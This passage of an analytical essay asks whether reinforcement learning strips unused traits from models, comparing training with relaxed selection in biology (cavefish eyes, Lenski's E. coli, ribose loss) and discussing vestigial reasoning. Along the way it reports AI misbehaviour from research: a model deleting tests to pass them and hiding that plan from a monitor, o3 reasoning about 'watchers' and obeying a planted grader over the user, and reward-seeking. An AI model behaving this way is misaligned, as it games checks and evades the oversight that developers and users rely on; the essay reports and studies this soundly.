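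To measure preferences, Brown and Young put each of the 108 agents in mazes with two objects and counted which one it reached first. They used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including some with new colours and shapes. Training had never required a choice between objects, but the agents chose fairly consistently. Scores based on three quarters of an agent's choices predicted its preferred object in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

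Across the whole set of agents, preferences from the first stage survived the second. For example, an agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on red crosses. How strongly an agent valued a feature depended partly on how easily the network learned it. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest.

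The second-stage mazes contained only the new object, so a preference for diamonds never affected the agent's reward. The same network learned both tasks, so the second stage could have overwritten the preference, but the preference persisted. This is direct evidence that a preference can survive training that neither rewards nor penalizes it.

The outcome was different when the two goals shared a feature. Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an agent's value for an object is the sum of its values for the object's colour and shape. Training on an object raises those two values until their sum reaches a fixed level. In a simplified version, that level is 1, every value starts at 0, and colour and shape rise equally fast. Each stage of training then raises both values by half the gap between their sum and 1.

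| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

An agent that already values red needs to learn less about crosses, because red alone makes a red cross fairly attractive. The agent in this example trains on red diamonds first and red crosses second, yet it ends up valuing a red diamond at 1.25 and a red cross at 1.

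The real agents showed the same pattern. Training on red crosses after red diamonds strengthened the preference for red and produced a much weaker preference for crosses than training on red crosses alone. Reversing the order could therefore change an agent's final preferences considerably. When the goals shared no features, Brown and Young found no strong effect of order. In the simplified model, too, a blue diamond and a red cross leave all four features at 0.5 in either order.

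They then tested the full model on 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. It predicted the preferred object in 88 per cent of clear cases. A version that used only the most recent stage of training was right in 77 per cent, and one that used both stages but not their order was right in 87 per cent. Earlier goals therefore had a substantial lasting influence, but their order mattered much less on average.

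The model also suggests how to remove an old preference. Training the agent in mazes that contain a worthless diamond lowers the value it assigns to diamonds, but only if it sometimes goes to the diamond. Training cannot directly discourage behaviour that never occurs, such as jokes that the coding model never makes.

Each agent had only one or two stages of training, and Brown and Young used a single type of network and one random seed per sequence. Much longer training might have further effects. In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) found that several measures of network complexity kept falling after an agent in a similar mouse-and-cheese game had essentially stopped changing its behaviour. This resembles the cleanup phase in the arithmetic networks. Such simplification could eventually remove the basis for an unused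 preference, but a network can also become simpler without losing any preferences.

### Human habits in StarCraft and Go

Agents that begin by imitating people resemble language models more closely, because they already have many human habits when reinforcement learning starts. DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned the strategy game StarCraft II from 971,000 recorded human games, then trained for 44 days by playing against a league of other agents. Imitation alone made it better than 84 per cent of ranked human players, and reinforcement learning raised that to 99.8 per cent.

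In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain why they kept AlphaStar close to human play. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units does worse when it first tries air units, because it uses them badly. A good air strategy also requires a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps, so random exploration is very unlikely to discover one. Throughout training, a KL penalty discouraged AlphaStar from moving away from the policy it had learned by imitation. In some games, AlphaStar also earned extra reward for following the opening sequence of buildings and units from a human game.

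AlphaStar may have kept some human limitations. The game interface let it select units anywhere on the map, which is harder for people, but Vinyals and colleagues write that it did not seem to take advantage of this, because of what it had learned from human play. A KL penalty also pushed it towards human play throughout training, so we can't tell from AlphaStar whether such habits would last without that penalty.

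A better-known claim about AlphaStar's habits is that it picked up spam clicking, the rapid issuing of commands that do nothing, which is common among professional players. In 2019, after an early version of AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, a blogger named Pietikäinen argued that it had learned spam clicking from human games and could not unlearn it. According to Boing Boing's summary of the argument, this would have forced DeepMind to relax the agent's speed limit, which then let it win fights with superhuman bursts of speed. This is only a hypothesis, and a commenter on *Looks like the Deepmind Starcraft AI relied on superhuman speed after all* pointed out that the original post contains the phrase "This is pure speculation".

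The recorded matches do not support the claim that AlphaStar's fast bursts were spam. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) examined five games between AlphaStar and the professional player MaNa. In one game, MaNa was fastest early on, when switching between groups of units without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar was fastest in combat. Korzekwa found 14 cases where AlphaStar averaged over 400 actions per minute for five seconds of fighting, with perfect accuracy and no spam clicking.

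Those bursts could still be indirectly connected to human habits. A commenter on *Did AlphaStar just click faster* suggests that DeepMind might have raised the limit because of spam clicks, and that training then turned the extra clicks into useful ones. If so, reinforcement learning removed the habit, the opposite of what Pietikäinen claimed. Counting the commands that had no effect, from the imitation stage through successive checkpoints, would help settle the question.

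A limit on how fast an agent can act normally discourages needless clicks, because each one leaves the agent fewer actions for everything else. But the limit on the later version of AlphaStar counted only non-duplicate actions, up to 22 in any five seconds, so it would have put little pressure on the agent to stop repeating a command.

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for the board game Go, provides a contrast because it had no human games to imitate. Earlier versions of AlphaGo first learned from human games by supervised learning. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero from scratch through self-play. According to DeepMind (2017), it became stronger than all earlier versions after 40 days. During training, it rediscovered some human opening patterns and later dropped some of them. Discover's *The AI That Dominated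 Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete* quotes the team's conclusion that it learned "fundamental elements of human Go knowledge" as well as strategies outside that tradition.

A later program, AlphaZero, also taught itself chess, and DeepMind (2018) reports that it independently found common human openings and ideas about protecting the king. So a human-looking habit in an agent that started from human games may not be a leftover, since training might have produced it anyway. Better candidates are habits that appear in agents trained on human games but not in equally strong agents trained from scratch.

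AlphaGo Zero abandoned some openings during training, which shows that long training can remove habits that once worked. In self-play, the opponent improves along with the agent, so a slightly weak opening may start to lose games. A check on a mathematics answer does not become stricter as the model improves.

### Reasoning steps that no longer help

Under RLVR, the reasoning a language model writes before its answer can also contain material that does not affect the score. *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a 2025 LessWrong post, argues that much of this material is left over from earlier in training. A step may have become common because it accompanied correct answers, even if it did not help produce them.

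The post's main example is *Do models say what they learn*, an experiment in which a model reviewed loan applications. Training rewarded answers that matched a hidden rule, such as approving Canadian applicants. Early on, the model sometimes approved a Canadian for unrelated reasons, such as the applicant's income. Reinforcement learning then strengthened both the approval and the irrelevant reasoning before it. Eventually the model learned to base its answer directly on nationality, while its reasoning text still covered other factors. Once nearly every answer was correct, the reward put little pressure on the text to change.

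This is hitchhiking, and in the loan experiment it varied with reward as expected. The experimenters tried rules based on different attributes and measured how often the model's reasoning mentioned the relevant one. After training, the model usually mentioned the attribute more if using it had tended to go with correct answers before training, and less if it had tended to go with wrong ones. For example, a model whose reasoning mentions income will probably favour applicants with a high income. That helps if the hidden rule is to approve applicants with positive net incomes, but hurts if the rule is to approve those with negative ones.

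To test whether the reasoning still mattered, one of the experimenters made the trained model answer immediately. Its answers followed the hidden rule 99.5 per cent of the time with reasoning. Without it, the figure fell to 73.6 per cent under the original prompt and 81.3 per cent under a prompt that asked only for a recommendation. The post concludes that the reasoning is mostly vestigial and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format.

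That conclusion is too strong. If guessing would be right half the time, the model kept only about half to two thirds of its advantage over guessing. The rest may have depended on the reasoning. The difference between the two prompts suggests format explains some of the drop, but a better test would first give the model a little practice answering without reasoning.

The post also discusses an OpenAI experiment in which a model could pass programming tests by deleting them. When only the outcome earned reward, the model stated this plan briefly and carried it out. When a monitor penalized it for mentioning the plan, it wrote a long attempt at the real problem and then deleted the tests anyway. The post speculates that the attempt was left over from a time when the model did try to solve the problem.

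A commenter objected that a length penalty would probably eliminate most vestigial reasoning, and the author agreed. Even without an explicit penalty, very long reasoning can run out of space before the model reaches an answer. The post suggests this might explain why OpenAI's model began leaving out words like "the" and "is".

### Words with strange meanings

Some reasoning text becomes hard for people to understand. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI examined the reasoning of its model o3 during reinforcement learning on difficult tasks, before any safety training. Words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare at first but became more common. They also increasingly referred to whatever might be monitoring or grading the model, even when nothing of the kind appeared in the task. Staff had to read many transcripts to notice the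 change because the words looked ordinary.

Other, stranger words included "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows", which OpenAI says sometimes appeared in reasoning that had broken down. GPT-5 used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organization, for almost anything related to safety or evaluation.

The words might be leftovers that once accompanied success, drift in text that the reward does not cover, or useful shorthand. A comment on *The Unintelligibility is Ours* argues for drift in o3's case, citing the phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Efficient shorthand would have no obvious reason to repeat a word. The post itself suggests that shorthand-like text may reflect what a model has learned about how people abbreviate, in which case it need not be especially efficient.

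"Watchers" is a better candidate for shorthand because its meaning became more consistent as the word became more common. But this consistency does not show that the word helps the model solve problems.

### Deleting the text

The most direct test is to delete or replace the words, let the model continue from the edited reasoning, and measure how often it succeeds.

| Explanation | Effect of deleting the words | Comparison of repeated training runs |
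|---|---|---|
| Leftover | Success stays the same | Similar words, if the same ones accompany success early on |
| Drift | Success stays the same | Different words |
| Useful shorthand | Success falls | Words may differ, but each run depends on its own |

Deleting words from a model's reasoning text can identify useful shorthand, but distinguishing leftovers from drift requires earlier checkpoints or repeated runs. Sullivan and Koller found that separate runs developed distinct language, which fits drift, although different runs could also settle on different useful codes. The explanations can also apply at different times, since a word might become common by chance before the model learns to rely on it.

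A drop in success after deleting the odd words is also hard to interpret on its own, because the remaining text is unlike anything the model wrote in training. Researchers could check for this effect by deleting the same number of ordinary words elsewhere. They could also replace the odd words with plain English. If deletion lowers success but replacement does not, the model relies on the meaning of the odd words rather than the exact wording. If meaningless filler works as well as the odd words, the model may only be using the extra tokens as time to compute.

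Researchers have also tested other features of reasoning in this way. Models trained with reinforcement learning often interrupt themselves with "Wait" and try another approach. *Backtracking is Decorative*, a 2026 ICML paper, removed the internal signal that triggers these interruptions. This roughly halved how often they occurred but did not change accuracy, across several model families and on both mathematical and other problems. The remaining interruptions might still have been useful. In the one model the paper examined in detail, three of the four parts of the mechanism existed before reinforcement learning, which added only the part that combined them.

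Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes a 2025 study of open models that found a similar surplus. Between 30 and 60 per cent of the models' reasoning steps had little effect on their answers to mathematics questions, and removing half the steps barely reduced performance. Reinforcement learning on final answers can therefore leave a lot of unnecessary text in place. These tests do not show why the text was there, since a step could be left over from pretraining or be a check that matters only on harder problems.

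Researchers could run the same test on o3 by replacing "watchers" with "graders" throughout its reasoning on ordinary coding problems. If o3 still solved as many problems, it wouldn't need the word "watchers" to solve them. Deleting every sentence that contains "watchers" would then show whether thinking about graders helps o3 solve the problems.

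## What biology shows about traits that no longer pay

Biology offers much longer records of unneeded traits than any training run. Some cave fish have lost their eyes, while whales still have small pelvic bones tens of millions of years after their ancestors lost their hind legs. *Relaxed selection in the wild* (Lahti, Johnson and colleagues, 2009) reviews what happens when a pressure that used to maintain a trait weakens or disappears, which biologists call relaxed selection. The coding model goes through something similar. In pretraining, an ability to joke lowers the loss because some of the text contains jokes, but it stops mattering once the model is rewarded only for passing tests.

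### Three ways to lose a trait

A trait can disappear because it harms the organisms that have it. Some mosquitoes resist insecticide with an altered enzyme that works less well in the nervous system, so resistant mosquitoes are often at a disadvantage where nobody sprays. The enzyme has this drawback everywhere, but the drawbacks of other traits depend on the surroundings. Stickleback fish grow more slowly while developing armour plates in fresh water, but not in salt water.

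Selection for one trait can also remove another if the same genes affect both. Biologists call this antagonistic pleiotropy. In cavefish, stronger signalling by a gene called *sonic hedgehog* produces more taste buds but also kills cells in the lens of the eye. Shared genes can protect a trait too. If an unused behaviour relies on the same brain circuits as finding food, a mutation that destroyed it would probably make the animal worse at feeding. Lahti and colleagues think this is likely for many behaviours, though they knew of no direct demonstration in a natural population.

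Finally, a trait can decay through mutation accumulation. Selection normally removes copies of a gene that random mutations have damaged. Once the gene no longer affects survival or reproduction, damaged copies can spread by chance. Suppose a population has N copies of the gene, and each has a probability u of mutating in a generation. About Nu new mutations then arise per generation. Each has a 1/N chance of eventually taking over the population, because every copy is equally likely to be the ancestor of all later ones. Neutral mutations therefore take over at a rate of Nu × 1/N, or u, per generation, whatever the population size.

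Lahti and colleagues expect a trait that reduces survival or reproduction to disappear quickly and a neutral one slowly. A trait that shares genes with something useful may never disappear. They could not test these predictions properly, because few field studies have measured how much a trait reduces survival or reproduction. But most studies that checked whether selection contributed to the loss of a trait found that it did, which contradicts the older assumption that useless traits decay without selection.

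Some traits disappear very quickly. Worms at a site polluted with cadmium lost most of their resistance within 9 to 18 generations of a cleanup, probably helped by non-resistant worms moving in from nearby. Other traits take far longer to disappear. California ground squirrels near Lake Tahoe have lived without rattlesnakes for an estimated 70,000 years. They have lost nearly all their resistance to the venom but still recognize snakes and throw sand at them. Arctic ground squirrels have lost both the resistance and the behavior after about 3 million years without snakes.

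A trait can also stop showing without any genetic change. Moose that grow up without predators are less watchful, but mothers quickly become vigilant after losing calves to returning wolves. Selection can act on a trait that an animal never shows only if keeping the ability reduces the animal's fitness, so such traits can last longer. The same reasoning applies to jokes that a model could make but never does.

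### Twelve populations of bacteria

Biologists need to watch a trait disappear to tell the three causes apart. In 1988, Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from nearly identical cells and began growing them on glucose, transferring them to fresh medium every day. Over the first 20,000 generations, their fitness on glucose rose by about 70 per cent, and most of the gain came early.

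Cooper (2000), in *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli*, asked why the bacteria seemed to be losing the ability to use foods other than glucose. If the losses were side effects of adapting to glucose, they should happen mostly in the early period of rapid improvement, and the same abilities should decline in most populations. If they came from mutations that selection didn't remove, they should build up steadily, differ between populations, and be much worse in three populations that had lost part of their DNA repair system and mutated about 100 times as fast.

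Cooper measured respiration on 64 foods with commercial test plates, in which a dye changes colour as the cells respire. Respiration on nine foods had declined across the populations by generation 2,000 and on 16 by generation 10,000, and the number had not risen further by generation 20,000. The three fast-mutating populations were not significantly worse than the others. Cooper and Lenski concluded in 2000 that side effects of selection were the main cause of the declines.

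### The loss of ribose

The clearest loss was the ability to live on ribose, another sugar. Mutants that could not use it had taken over seven populations by generation 500, and they made up at least 97 per cent of each of the 12 populations by generation 2,000.

Such a consistent loss suggests selection, but Cooper found that the ability was also unusually easy to lose. A piece of mobile DNA next to the ribose genes often causes their deletion. About one cell in 19,000 lost the ability each generation, more than 15 times the rate expected from ordinary mutations anywhere in those genes.

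Cooper then isolated seven new mutants from the original strain, which had not yet adapted to glucose, and grew each in competition with its parent. On average, the mutants were 1.4 per cent fitter. He and his co-workers later put working ribose genes back into two mutants and confirmed that losing the genes had caused the gain. This is the same kind of test as editing a joke out of a program and checking whether the score rises. By that test, the ribose genes lowered fitness rather than having no effect. The reason is unclear, but small and large deletions helped equally, so the benefit did not come from having less DNA to copy.

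These two measurements can be used to calculate how long the loss should take. Selection alone would take about 1,774 generations to bring the mutants from a single cell to half the population. Mutation alone would take about 12,800. (Cooper gives 18,519, but his formula mistakenly uses a base-2 logarithm instead of the natural logarithm.) Together they would take about 781, because a day's growth produces many mutants for selection to act on.

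In most populations the loss was even faster, because other mutations that improved fitness by around 10 per cent were spreading at the same time. Bacteria in this experiment do not exchange genes, so when such a mutation arose in a cell that had lost its ribose genes, the loss spread with it. In a few populations, cells without the ribose genes temporarily became rarer, probably because a strongly beneficial mutation had arisen in a cell that could still use ribose. *Emerging Adaptive Strategies Under Temperature Fluctuations in a Laboratory Evolution Experiment* describes how deletions of the same genes have recurred in later experiments on glucose.

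Even if the coding model stopped joking in every one of 12 training runs, a developer could not conclude from this that jokes lowered its reward. As the ribose case shows, some traits are easier to lose than others. The developer would need to test directly how joking affects reward.

### A challenge to the measurements

Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, repeated the respiration tests and got similar results. But the tests also showed a decline on glucose, the one food on which the bacteria had certainly improved. Apparently they had become worse at changing the colour of the tests' dye, whatever the food.

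Leiby and Marx therefore measured growth directly, mostly on foods where the respiration tests had shown widespread losses. Their counts come from comparing each evolved strain's growth rate on each food with that of the original bacteria.

| Generation | Strains | Faster growth | Slower growth | Share slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Normal mutation rate | 118 | 58 | 33% |
| 20,000 | High mutation rate | 47 | 41 | 47% |
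| 50,000 | Normal mutation rate | 80 | 52 | 39% |
| 50,000 | High mutation rate | 39 | 115 | 75% |

At 20,000 generations, gains outnumbered losses in both the fast-mutating strains and those with a normal mutation rate. By 50,000, five of the seven fast-mutating strains grew more slowly on essentially every food except glucose, while the normal strains still had more gains than losses. Leiby and Marx concluded that the main cause of decline was mutations that selection did not remove. They made an exception for the ability to grow on ribose, because its loss was early, universal and beneficial.

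Many of the declines were not complete losses, though a test at only one temperature could have made them look that way. The fast-mutating strains had stopped growing in 61 combinations of strain and food at 37°C, but in 35 of these they grew at 30°C. Leiby and Marx suggest that mutations had made the proteins unstable and that cooler conditions helped them keep their shape.

Some of the abilities that seemed unused may have been useful. The bacteria excrete acetate as they grow, and their growth on acetate improved more consistently than their growth on any other food. A researcher who considered only the glucose in the medium would have wrongly classed the ability to eat acetate as unnecessary.

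Cooper (2014), in *The Origins of Specialization*, accepted that respiration was a less reliable measure than growth, and wrote that both side effects and mutation accumulation had shaped the populations. He also explained why mutations that selection doesn't oppose take so long to matter. At the normal rate of about one mutation per genome every 1,000 generations, a population would collect only about 20 neutral mutations in 20,000 generations, spread over thousands of genes. At a hundred times that rate, it would collect about 2,000.

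It is also hard to predict which abilities will decline. *Experimental evolution of the grain of metabolic specialization in yeast* starts from the principle that similar tasks are less likely to interfere with each other, so adapting to one food should do less harm to the use of other foods on the same chemical pathway. Leiby and Marx tested a related idea with a computer model of *E. coli*'s metabolism. The ability to use foods that the cell processes much like glucose held up no better than the ability to use foods it processes very differently. *Simultaneous optimization of lignocellulosic sugar catabolism via systematic laboratory evolution* reports that selection on a single sugar led to trade-offs in unselected functions in another bacterium, *Pseudomonas putida*. How much an organism loses therefore seems to depend on the species and the conditions as well as on how narrow the selection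 is.

The populations with a normal mutation rate are the most informative about whether heavy training strips traits away. After 50,000 generations on glucose, they had kept most of the other abilities that Leiby and Marx tested, and often improved them. Intense selection for one ability therefore did not by itself remove the others.

### Why cavefish lost their eyes

Mexican tetras that live in surface rivers have eyes, while those in dark caves are blind and pale. Eyes would be useless in the caves but would still use energy. *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish* (2015) estimates that the eyes and the part of the brain that processes vision use 15 per cent of the resting energy of a one-gram fish, and 5 per cent for a fish of 8.5 grams, whose eyes and brain are smaller relative to its body. Darwin had attributed the loss of eyes in cave animals to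 disuse, because he couldn't see how useless eyes would harm an animal in the dark.

The energy saved by not having eyes favours blind fish only if food is scarce enough for the saving to matter. *Eyeless Mexican Cavefish Save Energy by Eliminating the Circadian Rhythm in Metabolism* (Moran, Softley and Warrant, 2014) found that cavefish also use 27 per cent less energy than surface fish because their metabolism does not speed up during the day. However, *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life* points out that few studies have checked whether these caves are short of food. One experienced observer doubted that they are, although conditions may have been different when the fish first arrived.

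In *Regressive Evolution in the Mexican Cave Tetra, Astyanax mexicanus*, Protas, Conrad and colleagues (2007) looked for evidence of selection by mapping the regions of DNA responsible for differences in eye size and pigment between cave fish and surface fish. In every region they identified for eye or lens size, the cave version made the eye or lens smaller. Some cave versions reduced the number of pigment cells, while others increased it. They concluded that selection had removed the eyes, but that the pigment could have been lost by chance.

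If ten regions affected eye size and each was equally likely to increase or reduce it, the chance that all ten would reduce it is about 1 in 1,000. The weak point in this reasoning is the assumption of equal odds. Random damage to a complex organ probably makes it smaller more often than larger, so mutations that selection no longer removes could also produce a one-sided pattern. The energy measurements and the genetic pattern are more convincing together than either is alone.

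Pigment loss in cave fish may not have been purely neutral either. *A pleiotropic interaction between vision loss and hypermelanism in Astyanax mexicanus* proposes that blindness at first made the fish darker, because fish use their eyes to adjust their colour to their surroundings. Producing the extra pigment would have used energy, so selection could then have reduced it.

Eye loss could also be a side effect of selection for other senses. *Evolution of an adaptive behavior and its sensory receptors promotes eye regression* links eye loss to a behaviour useful in the dark, and selection on the taste bud gene could also cause it. But Espinasa, Bibliowicz and colleagues (2014) found in *Enhanced prey capture skills in Astyanax cavefish larvae* that smaller eyes did not help young hybrid fish catch prey in the dark. That rules out one simple benefit of smaller eyes at one stage of life, though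 a gene could still improve feeding and separately shrink the eyes.

Blindness in another cave fish may have a different cause. A cave-dwelling *Eigenmannia* senses its surroundings with electric fields, which can use up to a quarter of a fish's energy. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* argues that a fish able to use this much energy must have enough food, so it probably lost its eyes through neutral changes. Two models could likewise lose the same habit for different reasons.

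### Traits that stayed, and traits that came along

Whale pelvic bones, once a textbook example of a useless leftover, lost their role in walking, but selection still acted on them. They anchor muscles that control the penis. *Sexual selection targets cetacean pelvic bones* (Dines et al., 2014) compared the bones across species of whales and dolphins and found that they were larger, relative to body size, in species where males appear to compete more strongly for matings. A pair of ribs measured for comparison showed no such pattern.

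Other traits may never have had a function of their own. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) compared such traits to the spandrels of a cathedral, the triangular spaces left where a dome rests on rounded arches. The mosaics there fit so well that a visitor might think the builders made the spandrels to hold them. Gould and Lewontin argued that biologists often make the same mistake when they invent a purpose for a feature that is only a by-product of how the body is built.

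The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that builders can support a dome in other ways, and that they may have chosen this one partly because it gave them good surfaces for mosaics. A model's by-products may also be avoidable. Even if the coding model's plumbing metaphors come from training it to explain faults clearly, it might be able to explain them just as clearly without the metaphors. A developer could test this by penalizing the metaphors and checking whether the explanations get worse.

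Soubki and colleagues' two examples of hitchhiking in animals are less straightforward than they appear. One is the tail of the male long-tailed widowbird, which is about half a metre long. Soubki and colleagues treat it as a trait that accompanies fitness without causing it. In 1982, Malte Andersson cut feathers from some males' tails and glued them onto others. The males with lengthened tails had more mating success, while males with shortened tails held their territories just as long as the rest.

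But Andersson's experiment was itself an editing test, and lengthening males' tails raised their mating success. Long tails earn mates because females prefer them, even if they don't help a male in any other way. This makes them more like a style that human raters enjoy in RLHF than like a joke that merely appears in good programs. Mating success is a large part of what sexual selection rewards, though it is not the same as surviving offspring.

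In the other example, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in 1959, selecting only for tameness. Within a few generations, some had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. Lord and colleagues (2019) object in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* that the foxes came from fur farms in eastern Canada, where breeders had already been selecting them for decades. Some of the traits, including spotted coats, existed before Belyaev started.

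This weakens the claim that breeding for tameness created the traits, but breeding could still have made them more common. A trait has to exist in a population before it can hitchhike on selection for another. Good evidence that this happened would be the traits increasing more in the tame foxes than in foxes from the same stock bred without selection. Even then, a trait could have spread by chance if a few of the tamest early foxes happened to have it. Similarly, a developer who first notices a verbal habit after reinforcement learning needs to check how common it was before that training.

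### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

The Price equation applies to any population whose members become more or less common, so the covariance between a trait and success applies to training just as it does to biology. The causes of that covariance differ more between the two.

A fish's eyes use energy even in complete darkness because they are living tissue, but a language model does the same amount of computation per token whether or not its weights would let it tell a joke. Writing jokes can lower the model's reward, but an unexpressed tendency to joke does not. Energy use is the best-supported explanation for why cavefish lost their eyes, and it has no close counterpart for dispositions that a model keeps but rarely shows. Weight decay is the nearest equivalent, but it is usually very weak in reinforcement learning.

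An even bigger difference is that genes mutate. Copying errors continue in every gene for as long as a species exists, and most errors that affect a working gene make it worse. Gradient training doesn't constantly damage weights at random in this way. If the sampled answers produce no gradient for a weight, the gradient step leaves it unchanged, so an unused disposition need not decay, however long training lasts.

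Interference from new learning can partly take the place of mutation, but it affects only weights that the new task also uses, and it fades once the model has little left to learn. Sampling noise is more like mutation because it is random, but a random change to a model's tendency to joke is about as likely to strengthen it as to weaken it. Even bacteria with normal mutation rates kept most of their unused abilities for 50,000 generations, so there is little reason to expect disuse alone to remove a model's traits within a training run.

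The size of a batch of sampled answers affects training much as population size affects evolution. Quadrupling a population halves the typical change in the frequency of an existing neutral gene variant from one generation to the next, and quadrupling the number of prompts in a batch likewise halves drift in training. Selection can also act on smaller disadvantages when populations or batches are larger.

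Suppose a batch contains 512 answers, of which half pass and a fifth contain jokes. Chance alone will typically make the pass rates of joking and other answers differ by about 5.5 percentage points, so a true advantage of one point would be too small to detect in a single batch. But if that advantage stays constant, its accumulated effect equals the typical accumulated effect of chance after about 30 batches, and is nearly six times as large after 1,000.

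The resemblance between a batch and a population does not extend to mutation accumulation, whose long-term rate does not depend on population size. Also, unlike the members of a population, the answers in a batch do not survive. Each bacterium passes on its own genome, and a variant is lost when its last carrier dies. Sampled answers all come from one set of weights, so a batch without jokes does not remove joking from the model.

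Traits can change together for two reasons, each with a parallel in training. In genetic linkage, separate genes spread together because the same organism carries both, as when the loss of the ability to use ribose spread with a more useful mutation. The closest parallel in a model is a joke and good code in the same answer, since GRPO gives both the same score. In pleiotropy, one gene affects several traits. Shared weights are closer to pleiotropy, because a single change to them can alter both coding and joking.

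A trait can keep hitchhiking for longer when it is harder to separate from the useful trait it accompanies. Bacteria that don't exchange genes cannot easily separate a useful mutation from a harmless one in the same genome. A language model can write the same careful code with or without a joke, so if the two merely appear together in its answers, the association may soon weaken as training also improves the code it writes without jokes. If coding and joking depend on the same weights, the association is harder to break, and training on code alone may not break it.

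Losses are also harder to reverse in bacteria than in trained models. Every ribose loss that Cooper examined was a deletion of DNA, and a cell that doesn't exchange genes has almost no chance of rebuilding the missing sequence. Gradient training adjusts a model's weights without deleting them, which may be one reason the models in Huang and colleagues' experiments relearned a suppressed behaviour so quickly.

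Researchers could study how models lose traits by adapting the comparison between normal and fast-mutating bacteria. They would train several copies of the coding model with the same reward, adding random noise to the weights of some copies at every step. If jokes faded only in the noisy copies, random damage would be enough to remove them. If jokes faded equally fast in all the copies, it would be more likely that they lowered the reward or that they disappeared as a side effect of learning to code.

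## Whether much stronger training would leave only reward-seeking

If training strips away unneeded traits, enough of it should leave a model that pursues reward and has no other lasting disposition. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader (the process that scores its answers) and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. In one of their examples, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for an odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model ignored the user's request in order to satisfy the grader.

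*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A game-playing agent that steers its boat in circles to collect points is hacking its reward, but it has no concept of reward to pursue. A coding model that refrains from cheating on its tests only because a grader might notice is seeking reward without hacking it.

### The argument for stripping

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

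1. Over a wide enough range of tasks, almost every trait lowers reward somewhere.
2. If training goes on long enough, even a tiny cost will make a trait rare.
3. A model that works out what each grader rewards does at least as well as one with a separate habit for each task, and does better on tasks for which it has no habit.
4. Enough training on varied tasks will therefore replace a model's habits with the pursuit of reward.

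Most traits plausibly reduce reward somewhat, but how much depends on what would replace them. Reward can make a model terse, but it can't remove its style entirely. The coding model has to describe faults somehow, and if it stopped comparing them to leaks in the plumbing, it might compare them to traffic jams, at the same length and with the same chance of passing the tests.

Training can also take a long time to noticeably reduce a disposition that lowers performance only slightly. Suppose joking lowers the coding model's pass rate from 60 to 59.9 per cent on every task. If the model kept only its successful answers and every change carried over fully to the next task, the joke rate would take about 1,900 tasks to fall from 20 to 1 per cent, ignoring chance. With batches of 512 answers, as in the earlier comparison with population size, the accumulated effect of this drop in pass rate would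 take about 3,000 batches to match the typical effect of chance.

Even if all three premises hold, they support only a narrower conclusion, that long and varied training removes traits that lower reward. A reward-seeking model could still have favourite words wherever it predicts that word choice won't affect its score.

### Competition between agents

A better-known version of the argument concerns populations. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a future in which minds that spend time on humour, art and friendship compete with minds that only work. If the minds that only work reproduce faster, they could eventually replace the others, even if nobody wants that. The blogger Scott Alexander generalized the idea in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). When competitors can gain an advantage by giving up something they value, those who do so tend to win,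 and the rest must follow or drop out. Alexander thought this could continue until the competitors had nothing left to give up.

One difference between competition and training a single model is that competitors face a rising standard, because each one's improvement puts pressure on the others, while a fixed check on a model's answers never gets stricter.

Leisure also uses time and resources that a rival could spend on growth, but a model's tendency to joke uses neither if the model never expresses it. In a population, playful minds die out when others replace them, but one set of weights can hold both a strong tendency to seek reward and a tendency to joke.

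Alexander noted that competitors with more resources than they need can keep other values, which can hold the process back. The coding model has spare resources on any problem it already solves within its length limit. A length penalty removes some of this slack, so the competition argument applies better to training that penalizes every token.

Competition between whole models is closer to what Bostrom and Alexander described, because developers choose which checkpoints to release and customers choose which products to use. But customers may prefer a model with some personality. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, adds that developers can select against reward-seeking. A developer could run an "honest test", which credibly offers the model a high reward for doing something harmful. A pure reward-seeker would take the offer, and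 the developer could then retrain or withhold it.

### Reward need not become the aim

In the 2022 post *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that people misunderstand what reward does. A training step strengthens whatever computation produced the rewarded action, and that computation need not involve thinking about reward.

Mallen and Shlegeris give one of Turner's examples, a cleaning robot with a circuit that makes it grab any trash in the centre of its view. Rewarding the robot for collecting trash strengthens this circuit. The robot gets better at the task, but it could do so without representing its reward. Similarly, rewarding the coding model for passing tests could strengthen a habit of checking what happens when a list is empty.

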